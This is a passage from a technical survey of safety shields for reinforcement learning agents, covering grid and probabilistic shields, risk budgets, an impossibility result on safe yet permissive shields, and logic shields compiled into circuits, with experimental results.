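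The way the shield is constructed makes such omissions worse. The shield is guaranteed to work only in environments that fit the model, so when the environment does something the model rules out, the game moves to a state that counts as won for the agent. From then on, the shield permits every action. A designer who wants the system to stop safely has to add a check for this case, much as ModelPlex adds a model monitor to its controller monitor.

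### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, while a post-shield lets it choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both enforce the same winning region, but they affect learning differently.

A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns, but it complicates how rewards are assigned. If the agent proposes Run and the shield substitutes Wait, the training process can penalise Run or credit it with the reward that Wait earned. Crediting Run gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and even penalising it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of actions,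 from which the shield takes the first safe one. In one of their grid tasks, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the shortest route.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compares pre-shielding and post-shielding on a simulated car that has to follow another car closely without hitting it. The agent trained with a pre-shield had an average cost of 6,912. An agent trained without a shield and then given a post-shield had a cost of 11,371, because it had learned a policy that relied on unsafe actions and the shield kept interrupting it. Choosing the replacement actions to minimise cost reduced this only to 10,768, and the shield then intervened 29% more often. This suggests that adding the shield after training, though convenient, wastes much of the training.

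### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five small tasks, using a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid with walls and bombs | 2 s | negative rewards only without a shield |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 s | negative rewards only without a shield |
| Car driving around a block | 2 s | no crashes with a shield; still crashing at the end of training without one |
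| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | not reported | no violations with a shield, similar score |
| Water tank | under 1 s | same final policy, learned sooner with a shield |

They plotted rewards as learning curves and did not tabulate them. As in Feng and colleagues' tests, the absence of violations follows from the theorem when the simulator fits the model. It was less predictable that the shielded agents would learn faster. They spent no time on crashes, and the robot could update its estimates for several actions at once when the shield corrected it.

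*Seaquest* also shows how much a shield can depend on good measurements. The agent learned from images of the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. On a real submarine, the shield would depend on sensors, as Hunt and colleagues' shield depends on its object detector.

### Grids for continuous systems

Speeds and positions vary continuously, so the game would have infinitely many states. Brorholt and colleagues divide the possible states into a grid of equal cells and play the game on the cells. In one of their examples, a player has to keep a ball bouncing by deciding every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it, and each cell covers a small range of heights and velocities.

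Grouping states into cells causes false refusals, as merging cells 2 and 3 did on the track. The shield would be conservative if it had an exact list of the cells reachable from each cell. For many systems, no algorithm can compute that list, so Brorholt and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They place evenly spaced sample points in each cell, simulate each action from every point, and record the cells where the simulations end.

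Sampling can miss a cell that the system might reach, but if the simulator is accurate, it never adds one that the system can't reach. When it misses cells, the environment has too few moves in the game, and unsafe actions can look safe. On the track, suppose the merged cell contains a single sample point, at cell 2. The simulation ends safely at cell 5, so the shield permits Run throughout the merged cell, and an agent that runs from cell 3 falls. Because the grid and the sampling err in opposite directions, the finished shield is neither a conservative nor a liberal approximation.

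Brorholt and colleagues tested shields for the ball with an agent that acted at random for a million episodes. They also computed a shield with JuliaReach, a tool that overestimates the set of reachable states, so the shield can err only by forbidding safe actions.

| Grid cells | How the reachable cells were found | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million | 2 samples per dimension | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
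| 0.9 million | 4 samples per dimension | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run found |
| 3.6 million | 4 samples per dimension | 19 min | no unsafe run found |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | refuses the starting state |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

The proof took about 130 times as long as computing the comparable sampled shield, and with a slightly coarser time step it produced nothing usable. After a million safe episodes, the chance of an unsafe one was below about five in a million, with 99% confidence. This bound applies to an agent acting at random, which Brorholt and colleagues chose because a trained agent may rarely try actions the shield would block. But an agent whose reward happens to increase near a state where the shield wrongly allows an unsafe action could take that action more often than the random agent.

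The voltage converter example shows that extra samples can reveal that a grid is too coarse. On the coarsest grid, two samples per dimension gave a shield that passed every test, but with three or four samples the method found more reachable cells and declared the starting state unsafe. It had found the first shield only because the sampling missed some transitions. On finer grids, the method still produced shields with the extra samples. The slowest case, an oil pump with 1.1 million cells, took 5 hours and 23 minutes.

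### Making the table smaller

A table with a million entries may not fit on a small controller. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes grid shields and then merges neighbouring cells into rectangular regions. The tool merges only cells with identical permitted actions, and only after solving the game, so the shield's decisions stay the same. On the track, this would reduce the five standing positions to two regions: cells 1 and 2, where the agent may run, and cells 3 to 5, where it may not.

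| System | Time to compute | Grid cells | Time to merge | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 218 s | 1,430,000 | 53 s | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 1,430 s | 136,800 | 21 s | 571 |
| Random walk | 82 s | 40,000 | 1.5 s | 60 |
| Water tank | 0.1 s | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

None of these shields allowed an unsafe run in 10,000 trials, which limits the failure rate to about 0.05%. This is much weaker evidence than the million episodes of the earlier study. The newer tool also draws random outcomes from the simulator, whereas the earlier method covered them systematically or used the worst case. The newer tool can therefore miss rare outcomes as well as states between the sample points.

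An agent trained only to avoid the effort of hitting the ball never hit it, and the ball stopped bouncing in all 10,000 test runs. When trained with the shield, the agent learned to hit the ball about 35 times in two minutes, and the ball never stopped bouncing.

Changing the variables works better than using a coarser grid, which would save time but makes the ball's shield less permissive and can leave no safe action anywhere. When Brorholt and colleagues replaced the ball's height with its mechanical energy, a grid of 1,300 cells was enough. The tool computed the shield in 5 seconds and reduced it to 79 regions. Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so a grid based on it fits the ball's motion more closely. Renaming variables improved Horn approximations in a similar way.

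### When the agent can't see the whole state

An agent with limited sensors may not know which state it is in. The shield tracks the set of states that fit everything the agent has observed. Like other conservative monitors, it permits only actions that are safe in all of them. If the agent on the track could be at cell 2 or cell 3, the shield blocks Run, just as it did when the model merged those cells. Here, though, the agent's limited knowledge justifies the block, which ends as soon as an observation rules out cell 3.

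The difficulty is the number of such sets, which can reach $2^n - 1$ for $n$ states. A maze with 101 states could have more than $10^{30}$, although many never arise. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the environment into parts, compute a shield for each, and permit only the actions that every part's shield permits.

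| Environment | States in the full model | Time for a single shield | Time for a shield in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps, size 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze with traps, size 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze with traps, size 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Escape from a faster robot, size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Interception of a robot, size 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

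Carr and colleagues say they can now handle environments two orders of magnitude larger, but the state counts they list show a smaller gain. The largest model for which they could compute a single shield had 10,368 states, and the largest counted model that only the new method could handle had about five times as many. For one still larger environment, counting the states timed out. They also report that agents with these shields reached higher rewards than unshielded ones.

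They prove that no sequence of permitted actions leads to a forbidden state. However, the theorem's conditions do not require that a permitted action always exists, and the agent can be left without one when it crosses from one part to another. Suppose one part of the track covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 and 5. The first part's shield can permit a run from cell 3 because the run ends outside that part, on cell 5, which is not the cliff. The agent is then already sliding when it enters the second part, and no action there is safe. Carr and colleagues start each part from every state in which the agent might enter it, so synthesis can reveal an entry state with no safe action, but the first part's shield would still need to forbid the run that leads there.

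### When the environment breaks an assumption

A shield's model may assume too much about the environment. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because pumping could cause an explosion. The shield can satisfy both rules only because its model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the original shield's behaviour is undefined.

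Their system checks the environment's behaviour against the assumptions at runtime. When it detects a violation, it pauses the agent and repairs the specification. It first weakens the assumptions to allow the observed behaviour, then uses a synthesis tool to test whether any shield could still enforce the rules. If none could, the system also weakens the rules and computes a new shield. The specifications use a restricted form of temporal logic called GR(1), for which synthesis takes polynomial time. GR(1) can still express goals that the agent must reach repeatedly, and the shield keeps those goals achievable without forcing the agent to pursue them.

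Weakening an assumption adds possible worlds, so it can only make the shield stricter, but weakening a rule may let the shield permit what the original constraint forbade. In the mine, if the system drops the assumption about methane, the rules require the pump to be both on and off, so the system must weaken one of them. The smallest logical change may not be the least dangerous, since a flood and an explosion do different amounts of harm. In tests on the pump and on *Seaquest*, Georgescu and colleagues report perfect compliance and near-optimal reward. But the check, like ModelPlex's model monitor, may detect a false assumption too late.

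### Tools, and the price of allowing no risk

Until recently, anyone who wanted a shield had to connect specialised verification software to their training code by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) extends the shield-synthesis tool Tempest with a Python library that works inside standard training programs. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. For a collection of grid worlds, the software generates the model automatically. The new version also adds sound algorithms for games that involve both chance and adversaries.

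In one of these grid worlds, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The shield treats the adversary as if it always made the worst possible move for the agent. On average over five training runs, the shielded agent learned the task quickly and kept clear of the adversary, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it well and its reward stayed low. Könighofer and colleagues found a smaller benefit with two delivery drones, where the unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward but took much longer and collided along the way.

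Building the model is still the hard part outside such grid worlds. Könighofer and colleagues write that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, often after removing features that don't affect safety. But Tempest lists every state of its model, which limits it to small models.

A shield can be too strict to be useful even when its model is perfect. In another of Könighofer and colleagues' tests, a drone had to deliver a package while the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. The shield that allowed no risk sent the drone the long way around a building, and it earned less reward than drones whose shields accepted a small risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield may block most actions when even a tiny chance of harm counts as unsafe, which is why some designs set a threshold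 on the probability of harm.

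## Shields that allow a small probability of harm

A shield that forbids any chance of harm treats a one-in-a-million accident the same as a certain one. Könighofer and colleagues point out that sensors and actuators rarely fail, but a failure can be catastrophic. Leaving failures out of the model is too optimistic, but letting the environment cause them at any time may leave no safe action. In a simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit, Heck and colleagues found that the classical shield permitted only 2% of the actions chosen by an agent that ignored safety.

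### A limit on total risk

A Markov decision process is a model of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state $s_0$, and a set of actions for each state. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far.

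Some states are bad, such as a crash. The rule is that the agent reaches a bad state with probability at most $\nu$:

$$\Pr(\text{reach a bad state from } s_0) \le \nu.$$

Setting $\nu = 0$ gives the classical shield's rule. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $V_{\max}(s)$ the highest.

This rule applies to policies, whereas the rules in earlier sections applied to traces. A single run, whether or not it ends in a crash, cannot prove whether a policy stays within a 5% limit. So $S$ now contains every policy whose total risk is at most $\nu$.

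### Why a threshold on each action is not enough

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Before deployment, a verification tool computes $r(s,a)$, the lowest probability of harm that the agent can still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The shield permits $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot r(s,a) \le \min_b r(s,b).$$

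With $\delta = 0.5$, for example, the shield permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. It stores the values in a table, so a designer can change $\delta$ during operation without recomputing them. The shield always permits the safest action, so the agent always has an action available.

They tested the shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from smaller mazes and left the dots out of the model because they don't affect safety. For one maze, this reduced the model from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. The shield looked ten steps ahead.

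| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Training games won without a shield | Won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 10 min | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | 18 min | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 61 min | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 5.5 h | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep them from surrounding the player, but the shield still raised the average score.

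The shield improves safety but doesn't guarantee a limit on total risk. The value $r(s,a)$ is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, but nothing forces it to. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make harm very likely.

A four-step example from Könighofer and colleagues shows how the risk adds up. At each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which causes harm with probability 0.1. The limit on total risk is also 0.1, so an acceptable policy can take B only once. Their shield permits an action if the agent could still keep its future risk within the limit. The agent could always switch to A after taking B, so the shield permits B at all four steps. An agent that takes B every time comes to harm with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 0.34.

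Könighofer and colleagues accept this result. A shield that counted past risks would forbid B to an agent that had already taken it without harm, and they argue that such shields tend to be too strict and hard to compute. Their position is reasonable for an agent in the middle of a run, since risks it has survived can no longer hurt it. But an operator who sends out 1,000 such drones and plans for at most 100 crashes could have about 344.

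The threshold can also be too strict. If the safest action has no risk and $\delta$ is not zero, the test with $\delta$ blocks every action that has any risk, including actions that the limit on total risk would allow. The threshold shield is therefore neither a conservative nor a liberal approximation of that limit.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues ask whether any shield could enforce the limit exactly. It would need two properties:

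- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the agent and shield together reach a bad state with probability at most $\nu$.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if the agent's own policy already keeps the risk within $\nu$, the shield never changes its choices.

The classical shield has both properties when $\nu = 0$. But Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model for which no shield has both.

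In their example, the agent's probability of death may be at most 0.5, and a fair coin sends it to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one. An agent that takes the fatal action in only one room, left or right, dies with probability 0.5, which is acceptable. An agent that takes it in both rooms always dies.

Suppose the agent is in the left room and about to take the fatal action. A strongly permissive shield must permit this, because the agent may be following the acceptable policy that takes the fatal action only in the left room. For the same reason, the shield must permit the fatal action in the right room. An agent that takes the fatal action in both rooms therefore dies every time, so the shield is not strongly safe.

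The shield lacks information that more computing time would not provide. Whether the fatal action is acceptable in the left room depends on what the agent would have done in the right room, and each run visits only one room. The argument also works for lower limits. For example, it applies to a limit of 0.1 if the coin toss happens in only one run in five and all other runs end safely.

If a shield allows two policies, it must also allow any policy that matches one or the other at every point. A shield that allows one policy that is fatal only on the left and another that is fatal only on the right must therefore also allow one that always kills the agent. Horn theories had a similar problem with the deletion rule, where allowing every acceptable deletion meant allowing the forbidden one too.

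### Keeping a running account of risk

A shield can still have one of the two strong properties if it makes an assumption about the branches it cannot observe. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic shield*, which assumes the agent would act as safely as possible there, and a *pessimistic shield*, which assumes the agent would act as dangerously as possible.

Let $s_k$ be the state at step $k$, $d_k$ the agent's choice there, and $p_k$ the probability of following the observed path up to that step. A choice can be random, such as taking either of two actions with probability one half. $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ is the probability of harm if the agent makes choice $d$ in state $s$ and then acts as safely as possible, and $Q_{\max}(s,d)$ is the probability if it then acts as dangerously as possible. After the choice at step $t$, the two accounts are

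$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr),$$

$$\text{incurred safety} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k\,\bigl(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k,d_k)\bigr).$$

The optimistic shield permits a choice if the incurred risk is at most $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$. The pessimistic shield permits it if the incurred safety is at least $V_{\max}(s_0) - \nu$. Otherwise, each shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

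In a three-step example, the agent can choose to take a 10% risk at each of the first two steps and must take one at the third. The lowest total risk is 0.1, the highest is 0.271, and the limit is 0.2. At the first step, the agent chooses the risky action with probability one half. Its total risk is then 0.145 if it acts as safely as possible afterwards and 0.2305 if it acts as dangerously as possible.

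| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Account after the first choice | 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405 |
| Condition for permission | at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 |
| Verdict | permits | blocks |

The optimistic shield can permit too much risk even though its account never exceeds 0.1. Suppose the agent always takes the risky action at the second step. The account rises to 0.0855 if the agent took the first risk and survived, and to 0.09 if it chose the harmless action. Both are below 0.1, so the shield permits the second risk either way, and the total risk is 0.2305. The pessimistic shield replaces the first choice with the harmless action, which raises its account to 0.081. Because this is above 0.071, the shield permits the risky action at the second step, for a total risk of 0.19.

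The optimistic shield is strongly permissive, so the policies it allows form a liberal approximation $U$ of the acceptable ones. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe, so the policies it allows form a conservative approximation $L$. With Horn bounds, a slower check could settle the cases that fall between the two bounds. A check based only on the current run cannot do this for shields, because whether a policy is acceptable also depends on branches the run did not take.

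### Saturated shields and how to build them

In the coin example, the pessimistic shield blocks the fatal action in both rooms, which is stricter than necessary. A shield could permit the action on the left and block it on the right, and no agent would then die with probability above 0.5. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if it could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Another saturated shield permits the action only on the right, and others limit its probability in each room, for example to 30% on the left and 70% on the right.

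As with greatest Horn lower bounds, there may be many saturated shields, and some suit the agent's task much better than others. Every model has at least one, but the proof of this gives no general method for computing one.

Heck and colleagues therefore approach a saturated shield step by step, using a log of what an agent did.

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take a history from the log and the choice the agent made after it.
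3. Provisionally permit that choice after that history, along with the earlier choices that led there.
4. Compute the highest total risk that any agent could now reach, by working backward through the stored histories and assuming the riskiest permitted choice at each.
5. Keep the new permission if this risk is at most $\nu$, and discard it otherwise. Then take the next entry.

Every shield in this sequence is safe, so the process can stop at any time. The order of the log affects which risks the shield allows, because pointless risks early in the log can use up the allowance before useful ones appear. For example, if a fatal action in the left room comes first, the shield accepts it and then has to refuse the fatal action in the right room.

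*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes the opposite approach, which forbids one action at a time until the worst-case risk is within the limit. The method chooses actions whose removal reduces risk most relative to how often a policy pursuing the goal would use them. Minimising the number of forbidden actions instead could cut off the starting state, which would make the agent safe by preventing it from doing anything.

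### Why the shield must not change during a run

Offline construction builds a shield from an existing log. An online shield instead starts by permitting only the safest actions and adds permissions after each episode (one complete run). It blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but may permit it from the next episode onwards.

Updating the shield at every step would let it permit an acceptable risk immediately, but the coin example shows that this is unsafe. If the agent lands in the left room and proposes the fatal action, the updated shield can permit it, because a shield that permits the action only in the left room is safe. If the agent lands in the right room, the updated shield can permit the action there for the same reason. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but the coin determines which one applies, so the agent always dies. Updating only between episodes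 avoids this because the shield is fixed before the coin is tossed.

The limit applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 0.05, about 1,000 of 20,000 training episodes could end in harm.

Heck and colleagues also build *memoryless shields*, whose decisions depend only on the current state. These shields need less storage, and anything learned from one history applies to every other history that reaches the same state. But they can't allow a risk only when the agent has avoided earlier risks.

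### What the shields permitted in tests

Heck and colleagues used four simulated tasks: the corridor (15 states), a power manager that must serve requests before its battery runs out (797 states), and two drone deliveries (1,859 and about 87,000 states). In each, they tested a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. They built the offline shields from a million steps of each agent's behaviour. Every task could be done without risk, so the classical shield reduced the risk to zero.

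The table gives some of the results for the greedy agent. Each cell shows the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

| Task and limit | No shield | Classical | Threshold | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% | 0; 2% |
| Power manager, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 84% | 0.050; 85% | 0.044; 84% |
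| Smaller drone task, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% | 0.054; 24% |
| Larger drone task, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% | 0; 16% |

The threshold shield in the table limits the difference in risk between an action and the safest one. The original version, which compares their ratio, behaved exactly like the classical shield because the safest action always had zero risk. The version in the table exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit. It often permitted either nearly everything or only what the classical shield permits. In the larger drone task it did better than the safe shields, permitting 92% of choices while staying within the limit, but a designer would have to measure the risk to know this.

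The optimistic and pessimistic shields were of little practical use. The pessimistic shield permitted almost exactly what the classical shield did, and the optimistic one often permitted nearly everything. With a limit of 0.05, the random agent in the corridor still came to harm 73% of the time under the optimistic shield. Both shields weight each choice by the probability of the exact path so far. That probability shrinks quickly when the agent acts at random, so later choices barely count.

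The shields built from logs also learned little from random agents in some tasks, probably because these agents rarely repeat a history. In the smaller drone task, with a limit of 0.2, the offline shield permitted 72% of the random agent's choices, no more than the classical shield did. The memoryless shield permitted 81%, with a 2.7% risk. History mattered more for the greedy agent in the same task, and there the memoryless shield permitted far fewer choices than the offline one.

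The online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 choices per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. These figures include simulator time. Episodes lasted 50 steps, and lengthening them to 200 slowed the online shield to 300 choices per second in the slowest task. The shields built from logs used between 27 and 432 megabytes of memory, while the classical shield used at most 11. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness with 40,000 steps of data.

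Permitting a larger share of choices does not necessarily help the agent do its task better, and Heck and colleagues did not report rewards. In the windy drone test by Könighofer and colleagues, the agents whose shields accepted a small risk (3% or 5%) also learned faster and earned more reward than the agent with no shield.

### Budgets set in advance

The impossibility theorem assumes that the shield observes only what has happened in the current run. An agent can supply the missing information by committing in advance to how it will divide its risk. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each state comes with a budget $q$, the highest probability of harm still allowed. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a budget $\alpha(s')$ to every possible next state. If it takes action $a$ with probability $x_a$, the shield requires

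$$\sum_a x_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s') \le q.$$

The average of the new budgets therefore can't exceed the current one. In the coin example, the agent starts with 0.5 and can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but it has to decide before the toss. The paper proves that any policy depending only on the current state and budget meets the limit on total risk. This shield is harder to add to an already trained policy because the agent has to choose budgets as well as actions.

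*RECREG* (2026) instead sets a budget $\varepsilon_t$ for each time step. The learning agent may act at step $t$ only if a backup policy could then keep the risk of harm within $\varepsilon_t$. If the budgets add up to at most $\varepsilon$, and following the backup policy from the start would also keep the risk within $\varepsilon$, the total risk is at most $\varepsilon$. This can be stricter than necessary. In the earlier four-step example, dividing a limit of 0.1 equally would give each step 0.025. The agent could then never take action B, though taking it once would be acceptable.

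### When the probabilities are unknown

Heck and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem for shields that have a complete and correct model, so collecting more data about the environment can't remove the conflict between safety and permissiveness. However, the theorem proves only that the conflict exists in some models. For example, a shield can enforce the limit exactly in a model with only one risky decision.

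The safety guarantees depend on correct probabilities. Suppose a shield permits the fatal action only in the left room, but the coin is biased and picks that room 60% of the time. The risk is then 0.6, above the limit of 0.5, and no rule in the shield detects the error.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, so they estimate the probabilities while the agent learns. If the data show only that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%, a strict shield blocks the action and a lenient one permits it. The strict shield permits fewer actions that are too risky, but it may prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show the action to be acceptable.

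Collecting those data can take many attempts, some of them harmful. Suppose an action leads directly to harm 10% of the time. With Hoeffding's inequality, one of the methods that Brorholt and colleagues use, the agent would need about 265 attempts to establish with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 20%. About 26 of those attempts would cause harm. Their shield also does not account for risks the agent has already taken, so it would not guarantee a limit on total risk even if its estimates were exact.

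*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a risk budget with a model that gives a set of possible probabilities for each transition. This protects against estimation errors if the true probabilities lie within those sets, but not against harmful outcomes that the model leaves out.

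## Shields compiled into probabilistic circuits

The shields described so far look up a state, or a set of possible states, in a model. A car that finds obstacles in camera images has only probabilities, such as an 80% chance that something is ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) feeds these probabilities directly into the safety rule. The resulting shield makes risky actions less likely instead of removing them.

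### One program for the rule, the sensors and the agent

The shield is a program in ProbLog, a language that attaches probabilities to logical statements. Yang works through a driving example in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023). Its program has three parts:

- **The agent's policy.** A neural network proposes to accelerate with probability 0.5, turn right with probability 0.2, and brake, turn left or do nothing with probability 0.1 each.
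- **The sensor readings.** A second network estimates the probability of an obstacle as 0.8 ahead, 0.2 on the left and 0.5 on the right.
- **The safety rules.** Accelerating with an obstacle ahead causes a crash with probability 0.9, and turning towards an obstacle causes one with probability 0.4. The car is safe if it does not crash.

The rules don't describe how traffic moves or where the car will be next, so they are much easier to write than the environment models that other shields need.

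A possible world fixes the outcome of every uncertain statement. This example has five actions, eight combinations of obstacles and eight combinations of rule outcomes, so it has 320 worlds. ProbLog multiplies the probabilities of the outcomes in each world to get that world's probability, then adds the probabilities of the worlds in which the car is safe.

The multiplication assumes that the statements are independent. This doesn't affect the driving example, where the safety of each action depends on a single sensor, but it can matter when a rule combines readings. In a racing game that Yang and colleagues use, turning left is unsafe if there is grass on the left but not on the right. If each side has grass with probability 0.5, ProbLog calculates a risk of 0.25, though the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The Google DeepMind monitor would use the worst case, 0.5.

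### Why each query is linear in the size of the circuit

Computing such a probability is #P-complete in general, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. If each of $n$ statements is independently true with probability one half, every world has probability $1/2^n$, so the probability of a formula is the number of assignments that satisfy it divided by $2^n$.

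The hard computation happens once, when the compiler turns the rules into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. The inputs to an "and" gate share no variables, and no two inputs to an "or" gate can be true together. The d-DNNF circuits mentioned in connection with Horn approximations have both properties. The probability of an "and" gate is therefore the product of its inputs' probabilities, and the probability of an "or" gate is the sum of its inputs' probabilities.

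Yang and colleagues give a small example in which a ghost is on the left with probability 0.8 and another is on the right with probability 0.1. The agent moves left with probability 0.6, moves right with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays put. The circuit computes

$$P(\text{safe}) = 0.2 + 0.6\,(1-0.8) + 0.2\,(1-0.1) = 0.5.$$

There are 12 possible worlds, but the circuit needs only a few additions and multiplications. In a new situation, the networks supply new numbers and the circuit stays the same. A query visits each gate once, so it takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

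Unlike Horn bounds, the circuit is exact, so compilation adds no errors to those already in the rules and the probabilities. But the circuit can be exponentially larger than the program.

### How the shield reweights actions

Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$, and $P_\pi(\text{safe})$ the average safety of its actions. The shield changes the probability of each action to

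$$\pi^+(a) = \pi(a)\,\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe})}.$$

In the driving example, accelerating leads to a crash with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, so its safety is 0.28. The average safety is 0.592.

| Action | Probability before | Safety | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
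| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The risk of a crash falls from 41% to 24%. Turning right becomes more likely even though it leads to a crash one time in five, because it is safer than the average action.

Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never lowers the average safety. If $X$ is the safety of an action drawn from the original policy, the new average is

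$$\frac{E[X^2]}{E[X]} = E[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{E[X]}.$$

The improvement therefore depends on how much the actions differ in safety. If all are equally dangerous, the shield changes nothing. It also does little to restrain a confident agent. If the agent accelerates with probability 0.99 and brakes with probability 0.01, the shield lowers the probability of accelerating only to 0.965, and the risk of a crash is still 69%.

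Chatterji and Acar (2024) state in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the method guarantees only greater expected safety than the unshielded policy, not safety at each step. This guarantee holds only if the program's probabilities are right. The shield removes an action only when that action's safety is exactly zero, and it sets no limit on total risk. The shield is therefore neither a conservative nor a liberal approximation of a rule against crashing.

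### Training through the circuit

A rejecting shield blocks an action but provides no information about how the learning algorithm should change the agent's network. The circuit consists of sums and products, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the network would affect the safety of the shielded policy. The agent can then learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

Yang and colleagues also add a penalty for unsafe policies, $-\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe})$, multiplied by a weight. They tested weights from 0 to 5 with noisy sensors. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 lowered the reward and increased violations in all six test settings.

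### The 2023 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested their shield in three simulated environments, each with an easier and a harder version. In *Stars*, the agent collects stars while avoiding stationary fires. In *Pacman*, the fires move. In *Car Racing*, the agent has to stay off the grass. They trained each agent for 600,000 steps and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. They compared their shield with an unshielded agent and with the rejecting shield of Hunt and colleagues, which received the same sensors and rules.

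The table gives the number of violations during training, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Environment | No shield | Rejecting, perfect sensors | Circuit, perfect sensors | Rejecting, noisy sensors | Circuit, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random slips | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
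| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Racing, smooth track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
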